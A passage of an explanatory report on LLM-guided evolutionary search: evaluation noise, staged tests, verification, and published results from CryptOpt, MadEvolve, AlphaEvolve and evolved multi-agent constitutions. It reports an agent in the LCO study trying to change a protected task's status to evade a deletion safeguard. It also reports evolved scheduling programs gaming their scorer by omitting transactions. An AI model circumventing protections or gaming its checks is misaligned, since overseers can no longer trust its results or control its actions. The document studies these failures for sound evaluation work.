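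Search makes the problem worse because it picks the best result out of many. If N candidates are equally good and the noise follows a normal distribution, the luckiest one will on average appear better than it is by up to σ√(2 ln N). For 1,000 candidates, this bound is 74 units in the example. The same slow growth limits lucky draws in the model by Brandenberger and colleagues. Averaging 16 trials of every candidate would cut the bound to about 19 but require 16 times as many trials. Testing each candidate once and then retesting only the finalists requires fewer. Oved and colleagues did this for transaction scheduling, where the evaluator generates a new random workload each time. They re-evaluated the best program from each run.

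Noise affects some search methods more than others. GEPA, one of the three open-source systems that Cheng and colleagues compared, tests each new candidate on a small batch of cases and rejects it unless it beats its parent on that batch. On a network problem with randomly varying start times, GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. With GPT-5, it exactly matched the score of the human-designed baseline in all three runs, while OpenEvolve improved on that baseline. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rejections to noise, but some of the rejected proposals must have been bad, so we can't tell from the rejection rate alone how many good ones GEPA lost. Cheng and colleagues recommend taking the median of several evaluations, since a single outlier hardly affects a median.

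### Cheap tests before costly ones

Most candidates fail to improve on their parent, so giving each one the full test wastes most of the testing time. A staged evaluator starts with quick tests and continues only with candidates that pass. If a full test takes ten minutes, a quick test takes ten seconds and 5% of candidates pass it, the average testing time per candidate falls from 600 seconds to 40. Even if the quick test wrongly rejected half of the good candidates, the search would still find good candidates more than seven times as fast as it would with full tests alone.

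*LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer*, from the AI company Imbue, describes a quick test of this kind in the company's open-source search tool. The language model receives some cases the parent got wrong and writes a child meant to fix them. The tool first runs the child on only those cases and drops it unless it does better on at least one. Imbue says this has often made searches more than ten times cheaper and faster, but gives no experiment to support the figure. The tool then scores the surviving children on separate data, so that a child can't score well just by fixing the cases the model saw.

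For computer systems, Cheng and colleagues suggest a longer sequence of tests, from a rough cost formula through increasingly detailed simulators to the real system. Each test needs to rank candidates in the same order as the next. If a quick test favors the wrong programs, it will eliminate the right ones before they reach the accurate test.

### How close a test is to real use

The stages of such a sequence differ in how close they are to real use, as well as in the resources they require. The table orders common kinds of test from the most distant from real use to the closest.

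| Kind of test | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Optimized code computes the same function as the original | Whether that function is the right one, and how fast the code runs |
| Exact computation | The number of vectors in a cap set | Whether the result has any use outside mathematics |
| Benchmark | Bins used on a standard collection of items | Whether real items resemble the collection |
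| Simulator | Makespan if every operation takes one unit of time | Whether the real system behaves like the simulator |
| Historical data | Profit on last year's prices | Whether next year will be similar, and how others would have reacted |
| Live deployment | Distance that drivers cover after a company adopts new routes | Whether something else caused the change, and whether it will last |

Scores that are closer to the outcomes people care about tend to be less certain. A live result usually has several possible explanations, while a proof settles its narrow question completely. Live tests are also slow and can do harm, so searches rarely use them to compute fitness. Most of the searches that Cheng and colleagues describe used simulators, partly because simulators can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. The simulator for spreading a model over processors has only 168 lines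 of code, so it can represent only a few features of a real installation.

### Formal verification in CryptOpt

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a computer can check, that a program meets a precise specification. CryptOpt, a search tool for cryptographic code, combines formal verification with measured speed. It builds on Fiat Cryptography, a compiler (a program that translates code into a lower-level form) that is proven to always produce code that computes the right mathematical function. All major web browsers use code from Fiat Cryptography for secure browsing. However, when an ordinary compiler turned Fiat Cryptography's output into processor instructions, the result ran significantly slower than the best hand-written code.

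CryptOpt makes small random changes to the instructions, such as reordering them. It times each version on the actual processor and keeps the fastest. A checker then proves that the final version computes the same function as the original code. The developers also proved the checker correct, so an error in the search or in an ordinary compiler can't let a wrong program through. Some of the resulting programs set speed records on particular processors.

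The main argument for proof is that it covers every input. A function of two 256-bit numbers has 2^512 inputs, and no set of tests could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A proof also removes the need to trust whoever wrote the candidate. CryptOpt makes random changes, but a language model could propose more drastic ones, and the checker would still reject any that changed what the function computes. Other people can easily recheck a proof, even if it was hard to find.

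A proof either passes or fails, so CryptOpt uses running time as the graded score and the proof as the validity check. The proof doesn't cover speed, memory use or any other property outside the specification. If the specification is wrong, a program can meet it and still do the wrong thing.

Proof is also unavailable for many procedures. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, which Cheng and colleagues note is a practical obstacle for searches that rewrite database queries. CryptOpt avoids this problem by making only the kinds of change that its checker can handle. To prove anything about a plan written in words or a set of customer service rules, someone would first have to define correct behavior precisely enough.

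### Past data and future results in MadEvolve

Historical data is closer to real use than a proof, but a procedure that would have worked in the past may not work in the future. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for programs that trade Bitcoin, using minute-by-minute prices split by date. They trained a small forecasting model on prices from 2022 and 2023, used profit on 2024 prices as the fitness, and tested the winners on prices from January 1 to October 10, 2025.

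A candidate could place one order every minute, with an amount and a limit price. The simulator filled the order if the recorded price passed that limit during the next minute. Profit was net of fees and the estimated cost of the candidate's own trades moving the market. Kvasiuk and colleagues ran separate searches in which the language models could change different parts of the program.

| What the search could change | Profit, 2024 | Profit, 2025 | Daily profit in 2025 as a share of 2024 |
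|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original program) | $83,000 | $47,000 | 73% |
| How much Bitcoin to hold | $533,000 | $271,000 | 66% |
| How to place orders | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 70% |
| Both of these | $973,000 | $473,000 | 63% |
| Both, and the forecaster's inputs | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 50% |

The last column adjusts for the shorter test period (283 days against 366). The original program earned 27% less per day in 2025, so the market accounts for part of every decline. The program from the search that changed only order placement kept almost the same share of its profit as the original. The program from the search that could change everything kept only half, probably because that search had more ways to fit the peculiarities of 2024. That program still had the best Sharpe ratio (return relative to variability) in 2025, at 5.65 against 3.82 for the original.

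A program can also increase its profit simply by placing larger trades, and the evolved programs traded far more than the original. Kvasiuk and colleagues therefore estimated what the original would have earned at the same volume, accounting for the higher cost of moving the market. On 2025 prices, the evolved programs earned 1.2 to 2.9 times that amount.

Their argument that luck can't explain the gains is partly convincing. They calculate that the best of 335 random variations around the original's profit would be expected to earn about $141,000 on 2024 prices. The evolved program with full freedom made $1,855,000. But the calculation keeps trades at their original size, while the evolved program traded about 15 times as much, so a large part of the difference is due to scale. The profits on 2025 prices, which the search never used, are better evidence.

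Another search evolved only the forecaster's inputs and scored them by forecast quality instead of profit. The new forecaster had 77 inputs instead of three and explained twice as much of the variation in returns on 2025 prices, though still only 0.34%. When Kvasiuk and colleagues put it into the original trading program, the program earned 2.5 times as much as with the old forecaster in 2024 but only 59% as much in 2025. The program's settings suited the size of the old forecasts, and the new ones were much larger. After they retuned eight settings for each forecaster on 2024 prices, the program earned $160,000 in 2025 with the new forecaster and $103,000 with the old one. Forecast quality was a useful score, but it didn't account for how the rest of the program would use the forecasts.

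All of these tests used the same simulator, so they don't measure the gap between the simulator and a real exchange. The simulator used merged prices from several exchanges and completely filled every order whose limit price was reached. Kvasiuk and colleagues say their results do not directly transfer to live trading.

### AlphaEvolve's reported results

Google has published many practical results from AlphaEvolve but rarely explains how it measured them. In May 2026, a year after introducing the system, Novikov and colleagues listed improvements in science, Google's infrastructure and the work of business customers. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July. In the announcement, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) named BASF, JetBrains and Kinaxis as successful early users but gave no figures.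 The technology news site InfoQ (2026) reported figures for several customers, taken from the launch material.

| Use | Reported result | Kind of test | Check from outside Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | Not stated, probably a benchmark | Praise from PacBio, a partner; no independent test cited |
| Power grids | Workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | Simulation | None cited |
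| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less write amplification | Not stated | None cited |
| Klarna, payments | Training speed of a large model doubled | Not stated, probably timed training runs | Customer result; no independent test cited |
| FM Logistic, warehouses | Routes 10.4% better, over 15,000 km saved a year | Not stated | Customer result; no independent test cited |
| Schrödinger, drug and materials software | About 4 times faster training and use of molecular models | Not stated, probably a speed benchmark | Praise from a Schrödinger manager; no independent test cited |
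| JetBrains, programming tools | Code completion delay 15% to 20% better | Not stated | Customer result; no independent test cited |
| Kinaxis, supply chains | Forecasts 22% more accurate, running time down 90% | Not stated, probably historical data | Customer result; no independent test cited |

The sequencing result comes from DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in the output of DNA sequencing machines. A director at PacBio, which makes such machines, said the improvement makes them meaningfully more accurate. PacBio is qualified to judge this, but it also benefits from the claim.

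The power-grid figure is for a neural network that proposes how much electricity each generator should produce. A proposal is workable if it respects all the physical limits of the grid. Novikov and colleagues do not say where the test cases came from, but in a shorter post Google says AlphaEvolve showed the potential to stabilize power grids "in simulations". Neither account mentions a grid operator. The network still fails in up to 12% of cases, so an operator would need another method for those.

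Write amplification is the amount of data a database physically writes for each unit of data it receives. If Spanner wrote ten bytes for every byte received, a 20% reduction would bring that down to eight. Novikov and colleagues present the reduction as an improvement to Spanner itself, which suggests live use, but they don't say whether the figure comes from the running service or from test workloads. They also report that new ideas for compilers reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. The clearest sign of adoption is that Google built a circuit AlphaEvolve proposed into the next generation of its AI chips, though the paper gives no performance figure for it.

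Among the customer results, the speed improvements are the easiest to trust, since a company can time its own software before and after the change. Klarna's search is also the only one with a reported size, roughly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. Accuracy figures depend more on the choice of test data, and neither Novikov and colleagues nor InfoQ describe the data behind Kinaxis's 22%. It is unclear from the published account whether FM Logistic's 15,000 kilometers is a distance its warehouses have already saved or a projection from past orders.

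## Adding alignment scores to fitness

An outcome score measures how well a procedure does its job, but people often care about its methods too. A sales script can raise revenue by misleading customers, and one team of software agents can finish sooner by stealing from another. Some researchers therefore add an alignment score to the fitness, meant to measure how closely behavior matches stated values, rules or preferences.

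"Alignment score" has no standard meaning, unlike makespan, which is the same quantity in every scheduling experiment. One score may be a count of attacks in a simulated world, while another comes from volunteers who compared videos. A high score means little unless the reader knows how the researchers produced it.

### Where alignment scores come from

In a simulation, ordinary code can count unwanted events. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved rule sets for groups of agents and subtracted points when one agent attacked or robbed another. Such a score takes little compute, is repeatable, and can be checked by anyone, but it covers only the events its author listed in advance.

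Misbehavior that depends on context is hard to detect with code, so a language model can judge it instead. *LCO* (Wan, Chen et al., 2026) uses such a judge to stop agents from drifting into harmful behavior while they pursue a goal. In one example, an agent had to delete every task with the word "Test" in its title. When it found that one task was protected from deletion, it tried to change the task's status to get around the protection.

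In LCO (LLM-based Constraint Optimization), the model writes three to five safety constraints for the job. It then proposes several next actions, combines the safer ones and rewrites the less safe ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the actions and picks one. If every action breaks the constraints, the agent stops. The candidates are single actions or short texts, but a search for whole procedures could use the same kind of judge.

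Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on situations in which people had marked the best action, and it chose that action 92.5% of the time. Because it sometimes errs, a search that keeps the candidates it rates highest will tend to accumulate ones it has overrated.

In one experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement. Toxicity tended to rise in 76% of these series of revisions without LCO and in 37% with it. If toxicity only fluctuated at random, it would rise in about half. Written constraints stating what to avoid lowered the figure from 76% to 42% on their own, which was most of the improvement. The evolutionary step alone lowered it to 61%. It helped less even though it had an advantage in this test, because the same toxicity classifier scored the candidates and measured the result. On tasks with software tools, GPT-4 alone behaved unsafely in 22.2% of cases. For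 GPT-4 with LCO, Wan and colleagues report 7.0% in their main results and 0.7% in a comparison of LCO's parts, and they don't explain the difference.

Human preference is useful for qualities that people recognize but can't easily define, such as good driving. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) evolves reward functions, which are short programs that give points to a simulated car, walking robot or robotic hand while it learns. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions per generation, and each one trains a separate agent. Ten volunteers then each compare 20 pairs of short videos and choose the behavior they prefer.

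The Elo system, familiar from chess, turns these choices into fitness. Every candidate starts with a rating of 1500. When candidate A meets candidate B, A's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between equals, E is 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points. If a candidate rated 1400 beats one rated 1600, it gains 24, but the favorite would have gained only 8 for winning. The ratings are purely relative, so the top candidate in a poor population can still drive badly.

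New evaluators judged the final agents. In driving, a skilled human scored 1586, the best REvolve agent 1575, and the best agent from a version with an automatic score 1529. Taken at face value, the 46-point gap between the two versions means people would prefer the REvolve agent about 57% of the time. Preference alone may not explain the gap, because the volunteers also ticked boxes for what they liked and disliked, and GPT-4 received these comments when it wrote the next generation. Hazra and colleagues report only two runs, since training one generation of drivers took about 50 hours on 16 processors. Volunteers also saw only clips of 30 to 40 seconds, so they could miss a rare but serious fault.

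### Four ways to combine the scores

Whatever its source, an alignment score has to be combined with the outcome score before the search can choose parents. The method of combination can decide which candidate wins. Suppose a company is evolving a procedure for answering refund requests. The outcome score is the percentage of requests settled at first contact, and the alignment score is the percentage of replies in which a reviewer finds nothing misleading. The population contains three invented candidates:

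| Candidate | Outcome | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 70 |
| Balanced | 80 | 85 |
| Careful | 60 | 95 |

Each method ranks them differently:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × alignment) | Fast, 84 | Balanced, 81.5 | Careful, 70.5 |
| Hard limit (alignment of at least 80, then best outcome) | Balanced | Careful | Fast is rejected |
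| Strict priority (best alignment, outcome only breaks ties) | Careful | Balanced | Fast |
| Pareto front | All three tie | | |

The weights determine how much a gain in one score makes up for a loss in the other. Here, one extra point of outcome makes up for a loss of 2.3 points of alignment. Fast wins whenever the outcome weight is above 0.6, Balanced wins between 0.33 and 0.6, and Careful wins below that. Some reasonable compromises can't win at any weight. If Balanced scored 72 and 80, neither of the others would beat it on both scores, but at least one of them would always have a higher total. A weight also has less effect than its size suggests if candidates hardly differ on that score. If every candidate had an alignment score between 95 and 96, differences in alignment could change the total by at most 0.3 points.

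A hard limit suits requirements that no gain should outweigh, such as CryptOpt's proof of correctness. REvolve's automatic score comes close to one, because a car that collides gets −1 and a walking robot that falls gets 0, however well each did before.

Raising alignment above the minimum doesn't increase fitness, so candidates tend to score just above it. Noise in the scores then lets through some candidates whose true alignment is too low. If the reviewer checked 100 replies, a procedure with a true alignment of 78 would pass a minimum of 80 about one time in three. If every candidate fails, the search still needs graded scores to make progress.

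Strict priority never accepts a lower alignment score in exchange for a better outcome, but it can give too much weight to small differences. If a reviewer checks 200 replies, a score of 95 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between 95 and 94 could easily be due to chance. Treating scores within a few points of each other as ties reduces this problem. Strict priority can also favor procedures that do nothing useful. A procedure that sends every customer the same bland acknowledgment misleads nobody, so it would score 100 for alignment and win even though it settled no requests.

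Selecting candidates by Pareto front avoids setting an exchange rate between scores during the search. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. A fourth procedure with scores of 75 and 80 would drop out, because Balanced is better on both. Fast, Balanced and Careful would all remain as possible parents, and the company would choose between them at the end.

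This method becomes less selective as the number of scores grows. Among 100 candidates whose scores are unrelated, the front contains on average about 5 candidates with two scores and about 14 with three.

### A constitution for six agents

Kumar and colleagues used a weighted sum, and they report enough detail to show how the choice of terms and weights affects the results. Their candidates, which they call constitutions, are lists of plain-language rules, in order of priority, for six agents in a simulated world. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, controlled all six agents and wrote the changes to the rules.

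A trial lasts 40 turns on a 6 × 6 grid. Three agents collect wood for a shelter, and the other three collect stone and gems for a market. On each turn, an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message or giving a resource away. It can also attack another agent, with a 25% chance of killing it, or try to steal, with a 40% chance of success. Every ten turns, a mechanism called the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two of the six remain at the end. An agent can improve its chances of remaining by working harder or by harming a rival.

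The fitness of a constitution is

S = max(0, 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict)

Productivity is the average completion of the two projects, and survival is the share of the six agents still alive at the end. Conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. A society with two survivors, perfect productivity and no conflict would score 0.6.

The search began with a "zero-sum" constitution, which instructs agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and look after themselves. It used three islands of ten constitutions each, which did better than a single island in a small comparison. Each candidate went through two trials, and the model received its score, productivity and conflict rate when writing the next version. The best score rose from 0 to 0.254 at iteration 11, 0.517 at iteration 18 and 0.577 at iteration 23. A complete run took about 180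 simulations and cost $50 to $100 in model fees.

The researchers compared the winner with the zero-sum rules and two other constitutions. One was an instruction to agents to be helpful, harmless and honest (HHH), principles that the AI company Anthropic has used for its models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the other in a single attempt. The table gives averages over ten trials, with each term's contribution to the score in brackets.

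| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 26% (0.131) | 0% (0) | 100% (−0.200) | 0 |
| HHH | 30% (0.149) | 33% (0.100) | 0% (0) | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% (0.254) | 33% (0.100) | 9% (−0.018) | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% (0.456) | 33% (0.100) | 0% (0) | 0.556 |

The terms for Claude's rules add up to 0.336 rather than the reported 0.332, a difference too small to matter. The ten trials of the evolved rules include the two from the search. If those two averaged 0.577, the eight new ones averaged about 0.551, so luck raised the two-trial score only slightly.

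The evolved constitution has seven rules. Under the top one, an agent carrying something its team needs must deposit it at once, before moving or gathering. Under others, agents must go after whatever their team lacks most and broadcast a message only when they find a rich supply. Under the HHH rules, 62% of actions were social, mostly messages. In one turn, an agent holding wood announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it, citing the honesty rule. Under the evolved rules, social actions fell to 0.9%. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents with the same precise rules can predict each other and have less need to talk. The simpler explanation is that each message used up a turn and earned no credit in the score.

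The comparison with Claude is less fair than it looks. According to the abstract, Claude had explicit knowledge of the objective. Its prompt described the game in detail, but left out the formula for S and stated that there was no explicit winner. The evolving model received scores throughout the search. The gap between 0.332 and 0.556 therefore combines the benefits of searching and of knowing the target.

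### What the constitution score rewards

Agent survival was the same under the HHH, Claude-written and evolved rules, and conflict was zero under both the HHH and evolved rules. The entire gain of 0.307 from the HHH to the evolved rules therefore came from higher productivity.

In practice, the survival term is an extra penalty for killing. The Overseer removes four agents whatever the rules are, so a constitution can only lower survival, by leading agents to kill each other. Kumar and colleagues instead describe the term as protection for the worst-off agents.

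The weights also allow productivity gains to offset violence. A single attack or theft raises conflict by ten percentage points, which lowers the score by 0.02, the same amount that four points of productivity add. The search would therefore accept a theft that raised productivity by more than four points. A killing lowers the score by a further 0.05 for the lost survivor, so it would have to raise productivity by more than 14 points.

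After ten attacks or thefts, further ones add nothing to the conflict term. A hypothetical society with 91% productivity, two survivors and constant theft would score 0.356, well above the peaceful HHH society's 0.249 and slightly above the score of the society under Claude's rules.

The evolved constitution didn't make this trade, but its protection against violence is weaker than HHH's. The HHH rules forbid attacks and theft outright. The evolved rules allow an agent to retaliate in the turn it is attacked, and this rule comes last of the seven. Its stated reason is the effect on fitness: "Minimizing conflict protects score." No violence occurred in either constitution's trials, so their equal conflict scores don't indicate how they would differ if someone attacked first.

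The productivity figures are also inconsistent with the published rules. The two projects need 300 units of material, and an agent can gather one unit per turn. Because of the eliminations, the six agents have only 180 turns between them, so they could gather at most 180 units, which is too little to finish 91% of the work. The simulation must therefore have differed from its description. The ranking may still be right if the same code scored every constitution, but nobody could reproduce the scores from the paper alone.

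### The test of the weights

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the result depended on their choice of weights by recalculating the scores with 27 combinations. They varied the productivity weight from 0.4 to 0.6, the survival weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and the conflict weight from 0.1 to 0.3. The evolved rules came first, HHH second and zero-sum last with every combination.

Any positive weights would have ranked the three constitutions in the same order, because each one dominates the next. The evolved rules match or beat HHH on all three terms, and HHH beats zero-sum on all three. Comparing HHH with Claude's rules, which the test did not do, would have been more informative because the weights affect that ranking. Claude's rules were more productive but less peaceful, so HHH would score higher if the conflict weight were more than about 2.3 times the productivity weight.

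The test also covers only finished constitutions. The search used one set of weights, which influenced every choice of parents over 30 iterations. It might have found different rules with a heavier penalty for conflict, but testing that would require new searches. Changing the weights can't correct a term that measures the wrong thing, such as a survival rate that rules can't improve.

### Evolution against deliberation

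In the follow-up *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) asked whether agents could do as well by making their own rules. In the deliberation condition, agents started with no constitution. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, and a majority vote decided which to adopt. The researchers compared this with fixed evolved rules and with no rules, using the same language model and nearly the same score. They ran ten simulations per condition in each of three games: a longer version of the gridworld, a public goods game and a trading game.

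| Game | No rules | Deliberation | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules were clearly better in the gridworld and the public goods game. In trading, none of the differences was statistically significant, perhaps because a good trade depends on private information that no general rule can account for. Survival was the same for every method within each game, so it again didn't affect the ranking. The evolved gridworld constitution has the same seven rules as the one from the original study, under almost the same names, so the gridworld result isn't an independent success for the search.

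In the public goods game, each of six agents receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among them. If all six contribute everything, each gets 15. If one keeps its tokens while the others contribute everything, it ends up with 22.5 and they get 12.5. An agent can also spend a token to take three away from another agent. Under the evolved constitution, agents must contribute all 10 tokens, announce this to the others, and spend one token to punish anyone who gave less.

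None of the 30 deliberations produced a rule under which agents pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues think this explains much of the gap, because self-governing agents are reluctant to approve sanctions against their own members. Twenty-nine of the 30 groups did adopt some kind of penalty, such as automatic deductions for low contributors, but the simulation had no mechanism to carry out these deductions.

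The scores also suggest that the punishment rule was rarely used. In the public goods game, productivity is average wealth as a share of what full contribution would bring over all 40 rounds. Agents stop earning when the Overseer removes them, so even perfect cooperation gives only about 0.75. The evolved rules averaged 0.744, so nearly everyone must have contributed nearly everything, leaving almost nobody to punish. The threat of punishment may have helped, but a plain instruction to contribute 10 tokens might have worked as well. The researchers didn't test the constitution without its punishment rule.

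They tested the same evolved rules in a changed game, lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.0 and then to 0.75. At 0.75, each token in the pool loses a quarter of its value, so the group does best if everyone keeps their tokens.

| Multiplier | No rules | Deliberation | Evolved at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

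The evolved constitution went from best to worst because its agents kept contributing even when this destroyed value. Their income per round fell from about 15 tokens to 7.5, but their score barely moved because it measures their wealth relative to what full contribution would bring at the same multiplier. At a multiplier of 0.75, that benchmark also falls by half, even though full contribution is no longer the best the group could do.

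The middle row gives another reason to doubt the explanation based on punishment. At a multiplier of 1.0, the pool returns exactly what the agents put in, so contributions can't change the group's total wealth, and only punishment can reduce it. Agents with no rules ended up about 13% poorer than agents with the evolved rules, so they must have been punishing each other though no rule required it. The evolved constitution seems to have helped by giving agents little reason to punish each other.

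Deliberating agents knew the current multiplier and could adjust their rules, while the evolved constitution stayed fixed. The result therefore shows that rules selected under one set of incentives can fail under another. Niranjani and colleagues never ran a new search at a multiplier of 0.75, so the result doesn't show how well evolution would do there. They suggest evolving an initial constitution and letting the agents amend it.

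### Opposed rule sets

Groups of agents can also have conflicting goals. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, divided six agents into a Blue and a Red team and evolved a separate constitution for each. They tried three fitness targets:

| Target | Fitness for Red | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | S_Red | Red doing well |
| Advantage | S_Red − S_Blue | Red doing better than Blue |
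| Opponent's loss | 1 − S_Blue | Blue doing badly |

The score S has the same weights as before, but its conflict term now counts only harm within a team. The researchers also removed S's floor of zero so that the search could still rank failing constitutions. The gridworld is larger and no longer has an Overseer, so the new scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

In one gridworld search, Blue kept the evolved constitution from the original study while Red evolved from hostile rules, with its own score as its fitness. Red's score rose from 0.483 to 0.602 in seven generations, but almost no rivalry developed. The correlation between the two teams' scores over 30 generations was 0.088. Red's fitness included nothing about Blue, so Red improved by completing its own projects.

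The own-score target had a different result in the public goods game, where all the agents share one pool. Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782, although Red had begun with rules for free-riding. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as an arms race that ended in balance, with Red learning to contribute enough to avoid punishment. But both teams may have approached the maximum score in this game, 0.8, simply because the fitness favored contributing. The score, as Kumar and colleagues define it, rewards use of the pool and subtracts points for free-riding. The balance also appeared at every multiplier from 1.2 to 3.0, which fits both explanations.

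The advantage target does create rivalry in the gridworld, because taking a point from the opponent is worth as much as gaining one. When Blue again kept the evolved constitution, Red stayed behind for all 30 generations, by 0.27 on average and by 0.08 at its closest. When both teams evolved, Blue led at first, but the gap closed and averaged almost zero over the whole search. Red did best, finishing 0.415 ahead, when it had the action logs of all six agents and Blue had only its own team's.

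When Red is scored on its opponent's loss, building things does not raise its fitness. With two trials per candidate, Red's fitness peaked at 0.871 in generation 5 and fell to 0.508 by generation 30, while its constitution grew from about six rules to eight or nine and regained productive rules. With five trials per candidate, Red's fitness was still 0.825 at the end. Kumar and colleagues conclude that noisy scores had allowed the model's habit of writing productive rules to take over. This is plausible, because five trials reduce the standard error by a factor of about 1.6 compared with two, but each figure comes from a single search.

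In a longer search with two trials per candidate, fitness reached 0.917 before falling to 0.516. None of these constitutions matched a program of about 20 lines that the researchers wrote by hand. Its agents walked to the nearest opponent and attacked, killing the whole Blue team by turn 8.

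## Overfitting to the scoring signal

A search keeps the candidates that score well, so any mismatch between the score and the task can end up in the winner. People use the word overfitting for several failures of this kind. A candidate can fit the test cases, which means that it does well on them but worse on others. It can win by luck if the evaluation is noisy. It can also be a scorer exploit, which scores well through a gap in the evaluator without doing the task. (A candidate that does the task but causes harm that no score measures is a separate problem.)

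These failures need different remedies, and a few simple tests tell them apart:

| Failure | Run again on the same cases | Run on new cases | Check the output in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the test cases | Same score | Lower score | Passes |
| Luck | Usually a lower score | Usually a lower score | Passes |
| Scorer exploit | Same score | Usually the same score | Fails |

### Fitting the test cases

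The bin-packing rule that does not allow gaps of 1 to 3 did best on the six-item example, using three bins. Suppose the next sequence is 4, 4, 4 and 4. Putting two items together would leave a gap of 2, so the rule opens a new bin for each item and uses four bins. First-fit puts two items in each bin and uses two. The rule's earlier score was genuine, but it depended on items of size 6 arriving later to fill the space.

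If the evaluator had included both sequences, first-fit would have won with a total of six bins against seven. Even so, no set of test cases could produce a rule that is best on both. The two sequences begin with the same three items, so a rule that places items as they arrive must place those three the same way in both. To pack the six-item sequence into three bins, it must give each of the first three items its own bin, which is already more than the two bins the other sequence needs. Which rule is better depends on how often each kind of sequence occurs, so the test cases should have roughly the same mix as real use.

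Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, while searching for ways to save memory. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy decides which of these results to throw away. The researchers evolved eviction policies with OpenEvolve and scored them on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that require a model to find and use information in a long text.

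Poudel and colleagues' early searches discarded only 12% of the cache. The best resulting policy scored 85.5 at that level, but it fell about 20 points behind existing methods with 25% discarded and about 40 points behind with 83% discarded. They then gave the policies different information about each token and ran the search with 83% discarded. The new policy beat five existing methods in all 12 comparisons with at least 75% discarded, although the search had used only one of the two models and the shorter of the two prompt lengths. Evolution contributed little to this result, since the hand-built starting program already scored 91.2 and the evolved one 91.4. The new policy still did badly on a different kind of task, an exploratory test with questions about whole books. It answered at most 10% correctly after compression, while one of the older methods answered at least 34%.

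Cheng and colleagues saw the same effect in their search for policies for running jobs on spot instances. When they tested candidates on a single pattern of machine availability, the evolved policies did worse on unseen workloads. Testing on varied patterns reduced the problem.

### Selecting on luck

The makespan example gave an upper bound on how much better than it is the luckiest of N equally good candidates looks. The exact average is somewhat lower. If s is the standard deviation of the noise, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x, then all N noise values lie below xs with probability Φ(x)^N, and the average is

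s × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

This comes to about 1.54 standard deviations for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With the example's standard deviation of 20 units, the winner would appear 31, 50 or 65 units faster than it is.

Candidates usually differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true makespans of 100 candidates have a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4, so the winner looks about 56 units faster than the average candidate. On average, only 10² / (10² + 20²), or one fifth, of this lead is real, about 11 units. The fastest candidate is probably about 25 units faster than average, but the search has most likely picked a different one.

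A lucky score does more damage if the search never tests the candidate again. Suppose a parent's recorded makespan is 50 units too short, and one of its children is truly 10 units faster than the parent. The child can beat the record only if noise shortens its makespan by more than 40 units, which happens about 2% of the time. The search will reject most real improvements until a candidate is lucky enough to beat the record.

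Lucky scores can also influence the advice that a system gives its language model. ShinkaEvolve periodically has a model summarize which strategies have worked and uses the summary in later prompts. On the network problem with randomly varying start times, its three runs with GPT-5 averaged 89.5 with a standard deviation of 18.7, compared with a standard deviation of 4.8 for OpenEvolve. Cheng and colleagues think ShinkaEvolve treated early noise as useful information, though three runs per system can't establish the cause.

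### A schedule with three transactions

The best-documented exploit in this field comes from transaction scheduling. Oved and colleagues ran the search systems OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX 40 times each on this task, with 200 iterations per run. EvoX also evolves its own rule for choosing parents. The evaluator scored candidates on three workloads of 100 transactions, using the formula given earlier.

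Before scoring a schedule, the evaluator checks that it is a valid ordering of the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all 100. A schedule with only one transaction therefore passes. The best program from AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction per workload and left out the other 99. The omission in OpenEvolve's best program was harder to spot, because the program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third.

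| System | Transactions scheduled | Total makespan | Score | Transactions per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
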